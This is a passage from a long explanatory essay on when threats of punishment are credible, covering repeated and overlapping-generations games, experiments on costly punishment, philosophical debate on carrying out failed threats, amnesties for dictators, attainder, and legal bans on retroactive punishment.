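An authority with a discount factor of 0.2 values all its future losses from backing down at only 62.5, so nobody believes it will pay 125 for detection. The highest detection rate it can credibly announce is 33%. At that rate, the cost of detection falls to about 56, while the value of deterrence falls only to 278. Backing down would save 56 now and lose 222 in every later round, and the authority values those later losses at about 56 in total. The number of offenders rises from 750 to 833. As the discount factor falls to zero, so does the credible detection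 rate, and everyone who can gain by offending does so.

A one-off punisher has no later round to protect, so it is like an authority with a discount factor of zero. A punisher who will probably have no later round is not much better off. In the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, Rasmusen (2005) explains that a constant chance of the game ending works like extra discounting. If the authority values next year at 0.9 of this year but each year has a 70% chance of being its last, its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, which is below the threshold.

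Ordinary governments should have little trouble keeping the promise to punish. The threshold in this example never exceeds one half, whatever the gains and fines, and a court that hears new cases every month gives the next case far more weight than that. A larger maximum fine also makes the promise easier to keep, because the authority needs to catch fewer people. With a fine of 4, the threshold drops to one sixth.

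A threat of jail is harder to make credible than a threat of a fine, because jail costs the authority money after the arrest as well as before it. But Baker and Miceli show that if the whole policy was credible before the arrest, the jail term is credible afterwards, because the authority can't get back what it spent on catching the offender. Similarly, a later punisher who already knows who cut down the wood has only the cost of the penalty left to pay.

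### The limits of reputation

A punisher with many cases ahead may still have no reason to carry out the threat if everyone knows which case will be the last. Rasmusen illustrates this with Reinhard Selten's chainstore paradox. A chain has shops in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. A price war would hurt the chain more than sharing the town's customers would, so its only reason to fight is to frighten off rivals in later towns. In the last town there are no later rivals, so the chain will share. Everyone knows this, so a price war in the nineteenth town would frighten nobody, and the chain will share there too. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth town and so on back to the first, even though it seems obvious that the chain should fight the first rival to frighten off the other 19.

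Few people believe that a real chain would behave like this. According to Rasmusen, the most successful answer drops the assumption that the rivals know exactly what sort of opponent they face. The landowner may be unsure about the council in the same way. If one council in eight would hold the hearing out of stubbornness, felling the wood costs the landowner 125 on average, while leaving it standing costs 100. A council that isn't stubborn then has a reason to act stubborn if other landowners are watching. Backward induction makes the threat worthless only when the landowner is nearly certain that the council will reason as in the table.

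A game with no known last round has the opposite difficulty, because almost any behaviour can be stable. The council could fine every violation indefinitely, with landowners leaving their woods alone as a result, or it could never fine anyone, with landowners expecting no fines. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem. Baker and Miceli's condition therefore shows when a reputation for punishing could survive, but not that one will arise, since a punisher who has never punished anybody has no record to lose.

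Reputation also depends on others learning what the council does. If the council drops a case and no other landowner hears of it, the council saves 60 and keeps its reputation. If new members have replaced the old council by the time of the hearing, they may not feel bound by its promises.

### Handing the decision to someone else

A punisher who expects not to carry out the threat can give the job to someone who wants to punish. The simplest way to create that motive is to let the enforcer keep the fine. If the council keeps the fine, a hearing costs it 60 and brings in 1,000, so it has a reason to go ahead even if it has no reputation to protect.

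Emons studied a government of this kind, which keeps the fines but also bears the harm that offenders do. Each person can offend twice, and the two fines together cannot exceed what the person owns. If the government can commit to the fines in advance, the cheapest way to deter both offences is to take everything the person owns for the first and nothing for the second. An offender pays the second fine only after paying the first, so the first is more likely to be collected.

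Suppose someone owns 100 and would gain 20 from each offence. The government then needs to catch one offender in four. When it catches a first offender, it can take the whole 100, but the person then has nothing left to lose and offends again. Or it can take only 20 and threaten to take the other 80 for a second offence. If each offence does harm of 60, taking everything leaves the government with 40 after the second offence, which is better than the 20 from the smaller fine. If the harm is 90, taking everything leaves it with only 10, so it charges the smaller fine instead of the 100 it announced. Because the government keeps the money, it will collect something, but that may not be the amount it announced. Emons finds that when the government would not carry out its announced penalty, its best credible policy is to charge the same fine for both offences, which requires more spending on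 detection.

An agent who profits from punishing may also punish people who have done nothing wrong. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* reports an experiment with 950 participants in which one player received $20 and either kept it all or split it equally with another. In some versions, a further player could take away $5 or $10 of the first player's money, whatever the first player had chosen, and sometimes received a bonus for doing so. The paper concludes that paying the punisher undermines cooperation. A likely reason is that sharing does little to protect a player from someone who earns a bonus for punishing either way. In the inequality *c* < *S* × (*p* − *r*), the bonus raises *r* along with *p*.

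Delegation also works only if the delegator can't take the decision back. A council that can appoint a prosecutor can usually dismiss one, and it will be tempted to when the first expensive case comes up.

### Automatic devices

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a person can gain bargaining power by giving up the freedom to back down. An automatic device does this by removing the later choice. The council could require the landowner to leave 1,000 with a bank. After ten years, the bank would return the money if the wood was still standing and otherwise send it to the treasury. Nobody would have to hold a hearing, so the landowner would have no reason to wonder whether the council would bother to hold one.

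But the device has to exist before the felling, and the landowner has to know about it, which makes the arrangement look very much like ordinary deterrence. A council that thinks of the device only after losing the wood is too late, and a punisher who does not yet exist would need someone alive now to set it up on its behalf. Devices are also crude. If a storm flattens the wood, the landowner still loses the deposit, and every such case weakens the reason to comply. The council could let an official make exceptions, but the official would face the same temptation to be lenient that the device was supposed to remove.

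### A taste for revenge

Some people punish at their own expense with no prospect of gain. *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, describes the best-known demonstration, an experiment with 240 students in groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 money units and could put any number into a common pool. Each unit in the pool paid 0.4 to every member of the group, so a contributor lost 0.6 on each unit while the group as a whole received 1.6.

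The students played six rounds like this and six in which they could also see what the others had contributed and pay to punish them. Each unit spent on punishment took 3 units from the person punished. The experimenters changed the groups after every round so that no two students met twice. A student who cared only about money would never punish, and a student who expected this of the others would never contribute.

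More than four in five students punished somebody at least once, and they mostly punished people who had contributed little. According to *Punish or perish?*, a review by the mathematician Karl Sigmund, average contributions started at slightly over 50% of the available money and fell over the following rounds when students could not punish, but started close to 60% and rose when they could. Students who contributed more after being punished did so in groups that did not include the punisher, so the punisher got none of the benefit.

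The possibility of punishment raised contributions immediately, before students could learn from being punished. They seem to have expected others to punish. Some, though, may have been willing to contribute because they thought punishment would stop others from taking advantage of them.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A responder who rejects an offer gives up money to punish the proposer for something already done, and nobody plays again. Sigmund reports that about two thirds of offers in modern societies are between 40% and 50% of the sum, and that responders usually reject the few offers below 20%. A proposer who expects a low offer to anger the responder has a selfish reason to offer more.

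Later experiments support the basic finding. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* reports that people punish about as much when others cannot immediately see it as when they can, which makes it less likely that they are trying to teach a lesson or impress an audience. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues found that willingness to punish varied a good deal between societies, but that people in every society they tested were more likely to punish less equal sharing (Jarrett, 2006, *Was altruism borne out of a universal willingness to punish?*).

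The taste for revenge is real, but other results suggest that it enforces good behaviour poorly, because people can't always avoid punishment by behaving well. *Antisocial punishment across societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports public goods experiments with 16 groups of participants around the world. In some places, people punished generous contributors as much as those who contributed little, and in some, this was enough to cancel the benefit of allowing punishment. *Punishment*, a review of the research, cites a one-shot game in which people who contributed nothing punished as much as those who cooperated.

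It is also unclear how such a taste lasts. Sigmund explains that in a population of punishers, people who contribute but leave the punishing to others do slightly better, because they avoid the losses that come with punishing. They gradually spread until too few punishers remain to restrain free-riders. He describes several attempts to solve this problem, none of them conclusive.

The students in these experiments were also punishing people who had just short-changed them, and it cost them a few coins. A council member who loved the wood might happily pay 60 out of anger in the first week. Settlers who arrive thirty years later never enjoyed the wood, so they may need a different motive to punish.

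### Whether carrying out a failed threat is rational

An angry punisher follows through without asking whether it makes sense. Philosophers have disagreed about what a punisher who does ask should conclude.

Gregory Kavka set out the problem in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), with nuclear retaliation in mind. In his example, a country can probably prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, although retaliation would kill many innocent people and achieve nothing. Kavka thought it could be right to form this intention and wrong to act on it. He also thought that a fully rational and good person could not form it, because they would know they had no good reason to carry it out, so they might have to become a worse person to protect the country.

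Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, involves no violence but has the same structure as a threat, in which the benefit comes from being ready to act and the cost comes from acting. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of illness and no lasting harm. The billionaire pays in the morning, and the person keeps the money even if they then decide not to drink. Once paid, they have no reason to drink. Kavka concluded that because they can see this at midnight, they cannot form the intention, however much they want the money.

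David Gauthier disagreed in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). He thought a person should judge the intention and the act together, as one plan. Suppose a firm intention to hold the hearing would reduce the chance of felling from 100% to 10%. The council's average loss would fall from 300 to 0.1 × 360 = 36, so it should adopt the intention. Gauthier claimed that if the landowner fells the wood anyway, the council should still hold the hearing, because having to hold it was part of a risk that was reasonable to take.

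Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a well-known argument against this sort of view. A robber threatens a man's children to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily so irrational that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but it doesn't follow that his actions under its influence are rational too. Similarly, the council may save money by becoming the sort of body that always punishes, even if each hearing it holds wastes money. By the time of the hearing, the council has already received any benefit from its intention to punish, and it is choosing between losses of 360 and 300.

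Gauthier's best reply is that a council that reasons like this will never get the benefit, because landowners will foresee that it won't carry out the threat. That is a good reason to want to be a different sort of council, but it is less clearly a reason to spend 60 once the wood has gone.

Gauthier later gave up part of his claim. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he argued that a person should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves them better off than if they had never made it. Drinking the toxin passes this test, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Carrying out a failed threat does not pass, because a council that loses the wood and then pays for a hearing loses 360, and it would have lost only 300 if it had never threatened anyone. On this later view, punishment after a single failed threat is irrational even for someone who takes plans seriously, though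 a council that makes many threats may still gain from them overall.

The landowner only needs to estimate how many councils would act as Gauthier recommended in his early work, without settling the argument. The question is more pressing if the target can predict the punisher's policy, because the policy then affects what the target does.

### Amnesty for dictators

Carrying out the threat against a dictator can do harm far beyond the expense of a hearing, because it may keep him in power longer. Other governments want a ruler to expect a severe penalty for atrocities before he commits any. Once he is committing them, an offer of safety may be the fastest way to make him leave. Larcom, Sarr and Willems (2013) study this choice and its effect on how rulers behave in *What shall we do with the bad dictator?*

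Governments have often chosen the deal. Idi Amin, whose regime in Uganda is thought to have caused about 300,000 deaths, spent his later years on the top two floors of a Saudi hotel and died in 2003 without facing trial. That year, with rebels surrounding the Liberian capital, President Charles Taylor accepted asylum in Nigeria. The fighting stopped at once, which may have saved tens of thousands of lives. But such deals also harm later victims. Larcom and colleagues cite a 1939 speech in which Hitler reassured his generals that nobody still talked about the destruction of the Armenians, whose killers had received an amnesty.

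The International Criminal Court, founded in 2002, was supposed to make these deals harder. Member states must cooperate with it and in principle may not shelter people it has indicted. Governments that strike a bargain anyway lose some credibility, but they may accept that loss if the ruler is doing enough damage.

In Larcom and colleagues' model, a ruler chooses how many atrocities to commit in each of two periods, and the outside world can punish him only at the end. After the first period, it can offer him an amnesty in return for stepping down. It has to judge how brutal he is from what he has done so far. Suppose it considers going back on its threat to punish him as bad as 10 units of atrocity. If it expects the second period to be like the first, it will offer an amnesty to any ruler who has committed at least 10 units.

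A ruler inclined to commit 9 units in each period would then face trial, while a slightly worse one would go free. If the amnesty is attractive enough, he will commit 10 units instead of 9 to get it. Suppose the court becomes tougher, so that the expected punishment rises by a tenth and breaking a promise becomes as bad as 11 units of atrocity. This ruler would cut back to about 8.6 if he had no prospect of an amnesty, but with that prospect he may go up to 11. A milder ruler who would commit 6 units finds the amnesty not worth pursuing and cuts back to 5.7. Larcom and colleagues call the increase in atrocities by middling rulers the "Terminator effect", after the nickname of the Congolese warlord Bosco Ntaganda. If the outside world realises that some rulers are exaggerating their brutality, those rulers have to behave even worse to convince it.

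Tougher punishment also deters some brutal people from seeking power. They tend to be the less brutal ones, so those who still take power are worse on average. Larcom and colleagues cannot say in general whether the total harm rises or falls. *On the perils of commitment to punishment when criminals are strategic*, a later version of the argument, extends it to other crimes in which the authorities know who the offender is but cannot catch him for some time. It predicts fewer crimes but more gruesome ones.

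The evidence for the Terminator effect is thin. Larcom and colleagues point to Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army rebuilt its forces after the court indicted him in 2005. He refused to sign a peace treaty in 2008 unless the court dropped the charges, and his troops killed at least 800 people in the three weeks from Christmas that year. But Uganda's army had attacked his camps earlier in December, so the killings may have been retaliation. Ntaganda's group attacked Goma after it emerged that the Congolese government would enforce his indictment, and a spokesman said the group only wanted negotiations. This case fits the model better, although Ntaganda got no amnesty and gave himself up in 2013.

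An amnesty also depends on a promise that someone might break. Nigeria eventually handed Taylor over, and in 2012 a special court sentenced him to 50 years in prison. Even after the handover, Tunisia's president Ben Ali accepted asylum in Saudi Arabia in 2011, and Yemen's president Saleh made an amnesty deal in 2012. Larcom and colleagues suggest that even a doubtful promise gains a leader time. The International Criminal Court's founding treaty also allows some bargaining. The UN Security Council can ask the court to postpone a prosecution for a year at a time, and the prosecutor can drop a case that would not serve the interests of justice.

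Among the rulers subject to the International Criminal Court, those already in power when it was founded in 2002 are most like targets of retroactive punishment, although it can try them only for crimes committed after its founding. They had already sought power under the old rules, so the court could not discourage them from doing so. It could still restrain some of them, but it could also provoke others into fighting for an amnesty. Larcom and colleagues therefore think it might have been better to limit the court to rulers who took power after its creation.

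Sweden's foreign minister, Carl Bildt, had a similar worry about Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. In January 2013 Bildt refused to support an indictment, arguing that it would leave Assad no option but to fight to the death. The court never indicted Assad, but he fought on until rebels took Damascus in December 2024 and he fled to Russia.

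## Punishers born after the act: chains of successive generations

Settlers who arrive thirty years after a landowner cuts down a wood have lost nothing by it. They may still have an ordinary reason to punish the landowner if younger people will later decide how to treat them. A landowner who foresees this has a reason to leave the wood alone, even if the settlers have not been born yet.

Economists study this situation with overlapping-generations games, in which each player takes part for a limited time and new players join before older ones leave.

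### A gift from the young to the old

Suppose each person lives for two periods, first young and then old, and every period has one young person and one old person. The young person can give the old one a gift, which lowers the giver's payoff by 4 and raises the receiver's by 8. Every young person follows the same rule and gives unless the old person wrongly withheld a gift when young. Withholding is wrong unless the rule called for it.

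Ann, Ben and Cara are born one after another. Ben does not exist when Ann is young. If she gives, she gives up 4 and later receives 8 from Ben, so she comes out 4 ahead. If she withholds, she keeps the 4 but does not receive the 8.

Suppose Ann withholds anyway. If Ben punishes her by withholding, he keeps his 4 and still receives 8 from Cara, because he followed the rule. If he gives to Ann, he loses 4 and receives 8, a net gain of only 4, so he has a reason to punish her. Cara has a reason to treat Ben as he deserves because her own successor will apply the same rule to her. Following the plan is the best choice at every point the game could reach, so the plan is subgame perfect, unlike the council's threat.

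State pensions have a similar structure. In *Optimal Sustainable Intergenerational Insurance*, Lancia, Russo and Worrall look for the best pension scheme that every generation would be willing to join. Under one common assumption about preferences, the pension people receive in that scheme depends on the contribution rate they paid when young.

Ben is willing to punish Ann because doing so saves him money. Suppose instead that each young person owns a wood and loses 4 by leaving it standing. A young person can also spend 1 to impose a penalty of 8 on the old person. If felling is the only offence, Ben won't spend the 1 to punish Ann, since Cara won't penalise him either way. Ann foresees this and fells her wood.

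The remedy is to make failing to punish an offender an offence too. Ben then spends 1 on punishing Ann to avoid a penalty of 8. Even if he neglected both duties by felling his own wood and sparing Ann, he would save only 5 and still lose 8. *Conventions Morals and Strategy* (2021) gives the example of drivers who keep to the speed limit because they fear the traffic police, and police who fine speeding drivers because they fear punishment themselves.

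### The last generation

Suppose everyone knows that nobody will be born after Cara. A gift would reduce her payoff by 4 and bring her nothing in old age, so she withholds. Ben will get nothing from Cara whatever he does, so he withholds too, and Ann does the same for the same reason. As in the chain-store paradox, the length of the chain makes no difference if everyone knows where it ends.

The arrangement can survive if nobody knows who will be last. Let *q* be the chance that another generation follows. A young person who gives loses 4 and gets back 8*q* on average, so giving is worthwhile only if *q* is above 50%. If people discount their old age by a factor of 0.9, *q* must be above about 56%. In the version with the woods, *q* must be above 62.5% even without discounting, because a young person who meets an offender can save 5 by neglecting both duties.

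A chain can therefore work even if it probably won't last long. With a 60% chance of each further generation, there is less than an 8% chance of five more, but each young person still gains by giving. The chance has to be above one half for every generation, though. If people know that there will be only a 40% chance of a generation after Cara, she will withhold, and the arrangement unravels back to Ann just as if Cara were certain to be the last. A chain like this gives no reason to punish to a punisher who has no successors, which matters for Roko's basilisk.

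### What the theorems prove

In the gift example, the old only receive. In most organizations, older people also have work to do, and someone about to retire has little to fear from colleagues. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, showed that people with limited careers cooperate more in an organization that goes on forever than they would in a one-off game. He also found that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks, because they have the most years ahead in which to lose by shirking.

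Colleagues may accept that older members do less. Dickson and Shepsle, in *Working and Shirking*, study groups whose members either contribute or shirk in each period. In one type of stable arrangement, people contribute until a set age and shirk afterward. In another, they also shirk when they first join.

Later theorems cover a much wider range of games. Suppose an organization has three members who each stay for 30 rounds, and one retires and is replaced every ten rounds. The ten rounds that the same three people spend together are an overlap. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved a version of the folk theorem, which says that such players can come close to any outcome that benefits all of them if their lives and the overlaps are long enough. A long life gives people more to lose by misbehaving early, and a long overlap gives the others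 time to punish them before anyone leaves. Salant (1991), in *A repeated game with finitely lived overlapping generations of players*, and Smith (1992), in *Folk theorems in overlapping generations games*, also showed that such cooperation is possible.

The theorems differ in how much weight players give to the future. According to *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games* (Kim and Morooka, 2024), Kandori assumed that players do not discount, though he noted that the result would still hold with slight discounting. Smith proved one version in which he fixes a long lifespan first and then makes the players patient enough for it, and another in which he chooses lifespan and patience together. The order matters because old age is further away in a longer life. With a discount factor of 0.99 per round, a reward 30 rounds away keeps about 74% of its value, but one 300 rounds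 away keeps only 5%.

Morooka (2022), in *A New Folk Theorem in OLG Games*, fixes the discount factor first and then makes lives long enough for the theorem to hold. Players receive a bonus in their final rounds, which discourages them from misbehaving just before they retire. If a younger player cheats shortly before a colleague retires, the main penalty comes after the colleague has left, and the colleague's replacement, who was not there for the offence, helps impose it. Anyone who fails to play their part in a punishment is also punished.

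As with any folk theorem, the outcome in which nobody gives can also be stable, because the young have no reason to give if they don't expect a gift in old age.

Prescott and Ríos-Rull (2000) argue in *On the Equilibrium Concept for Overlapping Generations Organizations* that a later generation in the same situation as the first must do as well as the first did. This seems to count against a threat to stop all gifts forever after one offence, because people living after the collapse could start the gifts again just as the founders did. The objection applies less to the rule that Ann, Ben and Cara follow, since the gifts resume as soon as Ben has punished Ann.

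### What successors need to know

When Cara sees that Ben withheld his gift, she has to decide whether he was cheating Ann or punishing her. That depends on whether Ann had cheated someone older, which depends on how that person had behaved. Cara therefore has to count how many people in a row, ending with Ben, withheld their gifts. If the number is odd, Ben did wrong. If only Ben withheld, he cheated Ann. If Ann withheld as well, and the person before her gave, Ben was right to punish her. If the person before Ann also withheld, after an earlier person gave, Ann was right to punish that person, and Ben should have given her a gift.

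Suppose Cara can see only what Ben did. If she gives nothing to anyone who withheld, Ben would save 4 by punishing Ann and lose 8 later, so he gives to Ann and her cheating goes unpunished. If Cara excuses everyone who withheld, nobody has a reason to give. Letting her see one generation further back doesn't solve the problem, because the run of withholding may extend back further than she can see.

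Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, proved that even mild limits on what people know about the past can rule out gifts if everyone follows a rule that leaves nothing to chance. Gifts can survive if people sometimes choose at random. For example, Cara could always give to Ben if he gave, and toss a coin to decide if he withheld. If Ben gives, he gives up 4 and is certain to receive 8. If he withholds, he gives up nothing and has an even chance of receiving 8. Both choices are worth 4 on average, so he is indifferent between them and is willing to toss a coin himself when he meets someone who withheld.

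But Bhaskar also showed that this arrangement is fragile. Suppose a good or bad harvest makes the gift cost Cara slightly less or slightly more than 4, and only she knows which. She gives when it costs less and withholds when it costs more. Ben's past behaviour no longer affects her choice, because what she can expect from the next generation does not depend on it. Ben therefore gains nothing by giving, and the gifts stop.

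Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, extended this argument to a large class of games in which people act one at a time and cannot see far into the past. Even if one player lives forever and remembers everything, stable behaviour survives small private differences in costs only if people ignore any past event that no longer affects what they can gain or lose. They therefore never punish an act merely because it took place. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that the theorems of Kandori and Smith assume everyone knows the whole history.

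The result does not cover games in which several people act at once. In an odd exception, a less detailed record also works better than a more detailed one. Suppose a gift costs 1 and is worth 2, and each young person knows only how many gifts the last two people made in total. The rule is to give only if that total is two.

If Ann breaks a long run of giving, Ben learns that the last two people made one gift between them. If he thinks Ann withheld, he expects Cara to give him nothing even if he gives, because she would see Ann's failure and his gift, which also total one. He therefore withholds, and Ann is worse off for having cheated. If he thought instead that Ann had given and the person before her had withheld, he would want to give, because Cara would then see a total of two.

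Bhaskar and colleagues argue that letting people pass on what they know does not necessarily solve the problem, because it is also stable for everyone to tell their successors nothing. They add that someone selling a firm would have reason to describe whatever past makes the firm most valuable. Ann would likewise have reason to tell Ben that she had given her gift, so a court register that she cannot alter would be more useful to him. In the case of the wood, the settlers would need a reliable record of who felled it, and their successors would need to know whether the settlers had fined the right person.

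### Laboratory tests

*Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment* (Offerman, Potters and Verbon, 1998) tested a game much like the gift example with 77 participants at Tilburg University. Participants took turns in a line, and each made one choice after seeing all the earlier ones. Each would earn 50 Dutch guilders if everyone gave and 30 if nobody did. Someone who gave and got nothing back earned 15, while someone who received without giving earned 70. After each turn there was a 90% chance that another person would follow, so giving could have been stable.

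Only 5 of 31 choices, or 16%, were to give. The researchers also asked everyone to write down a complete plan for playing the game. Of the 39 people who received no advice, 28 planned never to give, and only 2 planned to reward givers and punish the rest.

Another group read advice from an earlier participant, who recommended giving if everyone before had given and withholding otherwise. The share of gifts rose to 11 of 30 choices (37%). The statistical evidence for this difference is weak because each group had only four lines of players. Just over half of those who read the advice planned to base their choice on what others had done, but 42% still planned never to give.

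Even with the advice, people who withheld ended up with more than people who gave, an average of 42.50 guilders compared with 36. Givers received a gift in return 60% of the time, and withholders received one 29% of the time. The punishment did depend on what people had done, but this difference was too small to make giving worthwhile.

Offerman and colleagues then used a computer to combine the written plans in random order a million times. In the group with advice, giving started at 37% and soon fell to 7%, below the roughly 18% in the group without advice. Many of the plans stopped all giving after a single offence, so one person who never gave could end giving for the rest of the line. When the researchers replaced the recommended rule with one like Cara's, under which a person withholds only after an odd number of people in a row have withheld, giving rose to 23%. Each participant would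 still have done at least as well on average, and with less risk, by never giving.

*An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) compared groups that replaced one member at a time with groups that replaced both members at once. Newcomers paid attention to what had happened before they joined, as the theory predicts, but the experiment found at best weak evidence that the overlap from replacing one member at a time increased cooperation. A landowner would therefore have little evidence for expecting strangers to work out such a rule for themselves. But real institutions have written rules and years of practice, which the groups in the experiment lacked.

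### When the target is already dead

A chain of overlapping lives can connect people who never meet. *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* (1999) quotes David Gauthier's remark that generations do not arrive and leave all at once, so cooperation between people of neighbouring ages indirectly links people throughout history. But in the gift example, each penalty falls on a living person. If the landowner dies before the settlers arrive, they cannot punish the landowner. The prospect of punishment can then influence the landowner only through concern for heirs or for reputation after death.

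Suppose the settlers would fine the landowner's daughter instead. The earlier threat was worth 250, and sparing the wood would cost the landowner 100. If the landowner cares 0.3 times as much about the daughter's losses as about equal personal losses, the threat is worth only 75 and the landowner cuts down the wood. The threat works only if the landowner cares at least 0.4 times as much. Such a fine can't deter a landowner who has no heirs.

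*A “Super” Folk Theorem for Dynastic Repeated Games* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2006) studies families whose members each live for one period, with no overlap, and care about all later members. This concern for heirs serves as the discount factor. At 0.9, a child's gains and losses count for 90% as much as one's own, and a grandchild's for 81%. If everyone knows the full history, the game is equivalent to an ordinary repeated game between players who live forever. The settlers could then have the same reason to punish as a council with a long future, because if they failed to act, other families might later punish their children.

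The results change if people know the past only from what their parents told them in private. If there are at least three families and they care enough about their heirs, almost any outcome can last, including some that leave a family worse off than it could have guaranteed itself in a single round. This can happen because families come to believe different things about the past, and parents cannot pass on something their children would need to know.

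Inherited accounts can also keep a conflict going. *Social Memory Evidence and Conflict*, by Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, begins with the Serbs' 1989 commemoration of their 1389 defeat by the Turks, which an earlier work had linked to the Balkan wars of the 1990s. If a family may suffer for something its ancestors never did, the ancestors have less reason to behave well. False accounts of the past raise *r* in the inequality *c* < *S* × (*p* − *r*).

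English law punished heirs for centuries. A person condemned for treason or another serious crime became attainted, which meant losing property and legal standing. Attainder also brought "corruption of blood", under which nobody could inherit from or through the offender. A man could lose his grandfather's land because his claim passed through an attainted father. In his *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone defended forfeiture partly as a deterrent, since love of his family, as well as fear for himself, might restrain a man.

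Parliament could also attaint people who were already dead. In 1660 it attainted Oliver Cromwell, who had died two years earlier, for his part in the execution of Charles I. The following January the authorities dug up his body and hanged it at Tyburn. Although Cromwell was beyond harm, the prospect of similar treatment could worry a living rebel who cared about his children's inheritance or his own name.

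The Crown usually gained the land of a condemned traitor, so it had a reason to carry out the threat even when doing so could no longer influence the traitor. This also gave it a reason to accuse innocent rich families, so loyalty protected them less. Parliament abolished corruption of blood and forfeiture for treason and felony in 1870.

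## Why legal systems restrict punishment for past conduct

A council that drops the case once the trees are down is too lenient, but governments can also be too harsh. Once people have acted, a government that needs money may be tempted to take it from anyone who has it, including people who did everything the government asked.

The standard example of time inconsistency in economics is the capital levy, a one-off tax on wealth that people have already built up. Suppose a landowner can spend 100 on an orchard that will yield one crop worth 130. The government promises to take only 20, leaving the landowner with 110. Once the trees are planted, the government can take 40 without reducing the crop, whereas a tax on future work would make people work less. A landowner who foresees this expects to keep only 90 and doesn't plant. The government then collects nothing, and the country misses a gain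 of 30.

The levy gives landowners no reason to behave well. A landowner who felled an old wood and one who left it standing pay the same tax on their orchards, so for felling *p* equals *r*. The levy does treat people who planted orchards differently from people who did not, but it leaves the planters worse off.

The government may restrain itself to protect its reputation. If it takes 40 this year, it gains an extra 20 now but loses 20 in every later year, because nobody plants again. Restraint is worthwhile if the government's yearly discount factor is at least one half. If it could seize the whole crop, it would gain an extra 110, and the discount factor would have to be about 0.85. A higher maximum tax therefore makes a promise of restraint harder to keep, whereas a higher maximum fine made a promise to punish easier to keep in Baker and Miceli's model. As a result, a government can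 end up richer if the constitution limits what it may take.

In *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice* (1990), the economic historian Barry Eichengreen argued that a capital levy need not, in principle, discourage saving if it came only after a rare and obvious emergency such as a major war. But when European countries debated levies after the First World War, the delay gave people time to move their money out of reach. The one clear success he found was in Japan after the Second World War, when the country was under military occupation.

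### The ban in criminal law

The US Constitution bars Congress and the states from passing ex post facto laws. The Supreme Court interpreted this ban in *Calder v. Bull* (1798), a dispute over a will. After a Connecticut court rejected the will, the state legislature ordered a new hearing. The people who then lost the inheritance complained that the legislature had changed the rules after the event. The Court ruled against them because it read the ban as covering only criminal laws.

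Justice Samuel Chase listed the laws he thought the US Constitution's ban on ex post facto laws covered. A legislature may not make a crime of an act that was innocent when someone did it, treat a past crime as a more serious one, or increase its punishment. It also may not let a court convict on less evidence than the law required at the time of the act. Laws of this last kind change neither the offence nor the sentence, but they make conviction more likely for guilty and innocent people alike. The Supreme Court relied on this category in *Carmell v. Texas* (2000), after Texas had dropped a rule requiring evidence beyond the victim's own testimony in some sexual offence cases.

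Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, signed in 1950, bars courts from convicting someone for anything that was not an offence under national or international law when it was done, or imposing a heavier penalty than the one that applied then. Governments may not suspend it even in wartime. More than 170 countries have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty with a similar article. The law professor Kenneth Gallant, in *The Principle of Legality in International and Comparative Criminal Law* (2009), found a ban on retroactive crimes in the constitutions of more than four fifths of UN member states.

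Judges change the law too, and Article 7 limits them less strictly. In 1991 English judges abolished the rule that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. Two men who had acted before that ruling complained to the European Court of Human Rights. In *S.W. v. United Kingdom* and *C.R. v. United Kingdom* (1995), the Court rejected their complaints, partly because English judges had been narrowing the husband's immunity for years and a person could reasonably foresee its end.

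This is a much narrower version of the argument that people should prepare for likely changes in the law. A defendant must foresee how judges will develop an existing offence, but a legislature that creates a new offence cannot apply it to last year's conduct merely because everyone expected it.

### Notice, blame and arbitrary power

The usual reason for banning retroactive punishment is that people need notice of what the law forbids. They cannot obey a rule that does not exist yet, and if they have to guess at future crimes, they may avoid harmless acts as well as harmful ones. But notice alone cannot justify the whole ban, because someone punished retroactively may have fully expected it, and few people read the criminal code before they act anyway.

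Another reason is that people whose acts were lawful at the time are less to blame, because they haven't shown a willingness to defy the law. This argument is persuasive if the new crime is selling an unlicensed chemical, but much less so if it is a massacre, which people can know to be wrong without a statute.

The ban also protects people from a government that wants to hurt its opponents. A legislature that creates an offence after the event already knows who did what, and can define the offence to fit a particular person. Thomas Hobbes, who argued for giving rulers more power than most philosophers would, wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that harm inflicted for an act done before any law forbade it is not punishment but "an act of hostility".

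The landowner example illustrates how such a government changes incentives. The chance of a fine of 1,000 was 30% after felling the wood and 5% after leaving it alone. Suppose there is now also a 20% chance that a hostile council will take office and find some reason to fine the landowner either way. The chances of a fine rise to 44% and 24%, so the average penalty for felling, compared with leaving the wood alone, falls from 250 to 200. That is still enough to protect the wood. The larger change is that a landowner who obeys now loses an average of 240 in fines, up from 50.

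Banning retroactive punishment removes the influence that an expected retroactive law could have had on conduct. In criminal law this loss is usually small, because most acts that deserve prison are already crimes, and a legislature that discovers a new kind of wrongdoing can forbid it from then on. The difficult cases arise when the state itself ordered or permitted the acts.

### When the new law is milder

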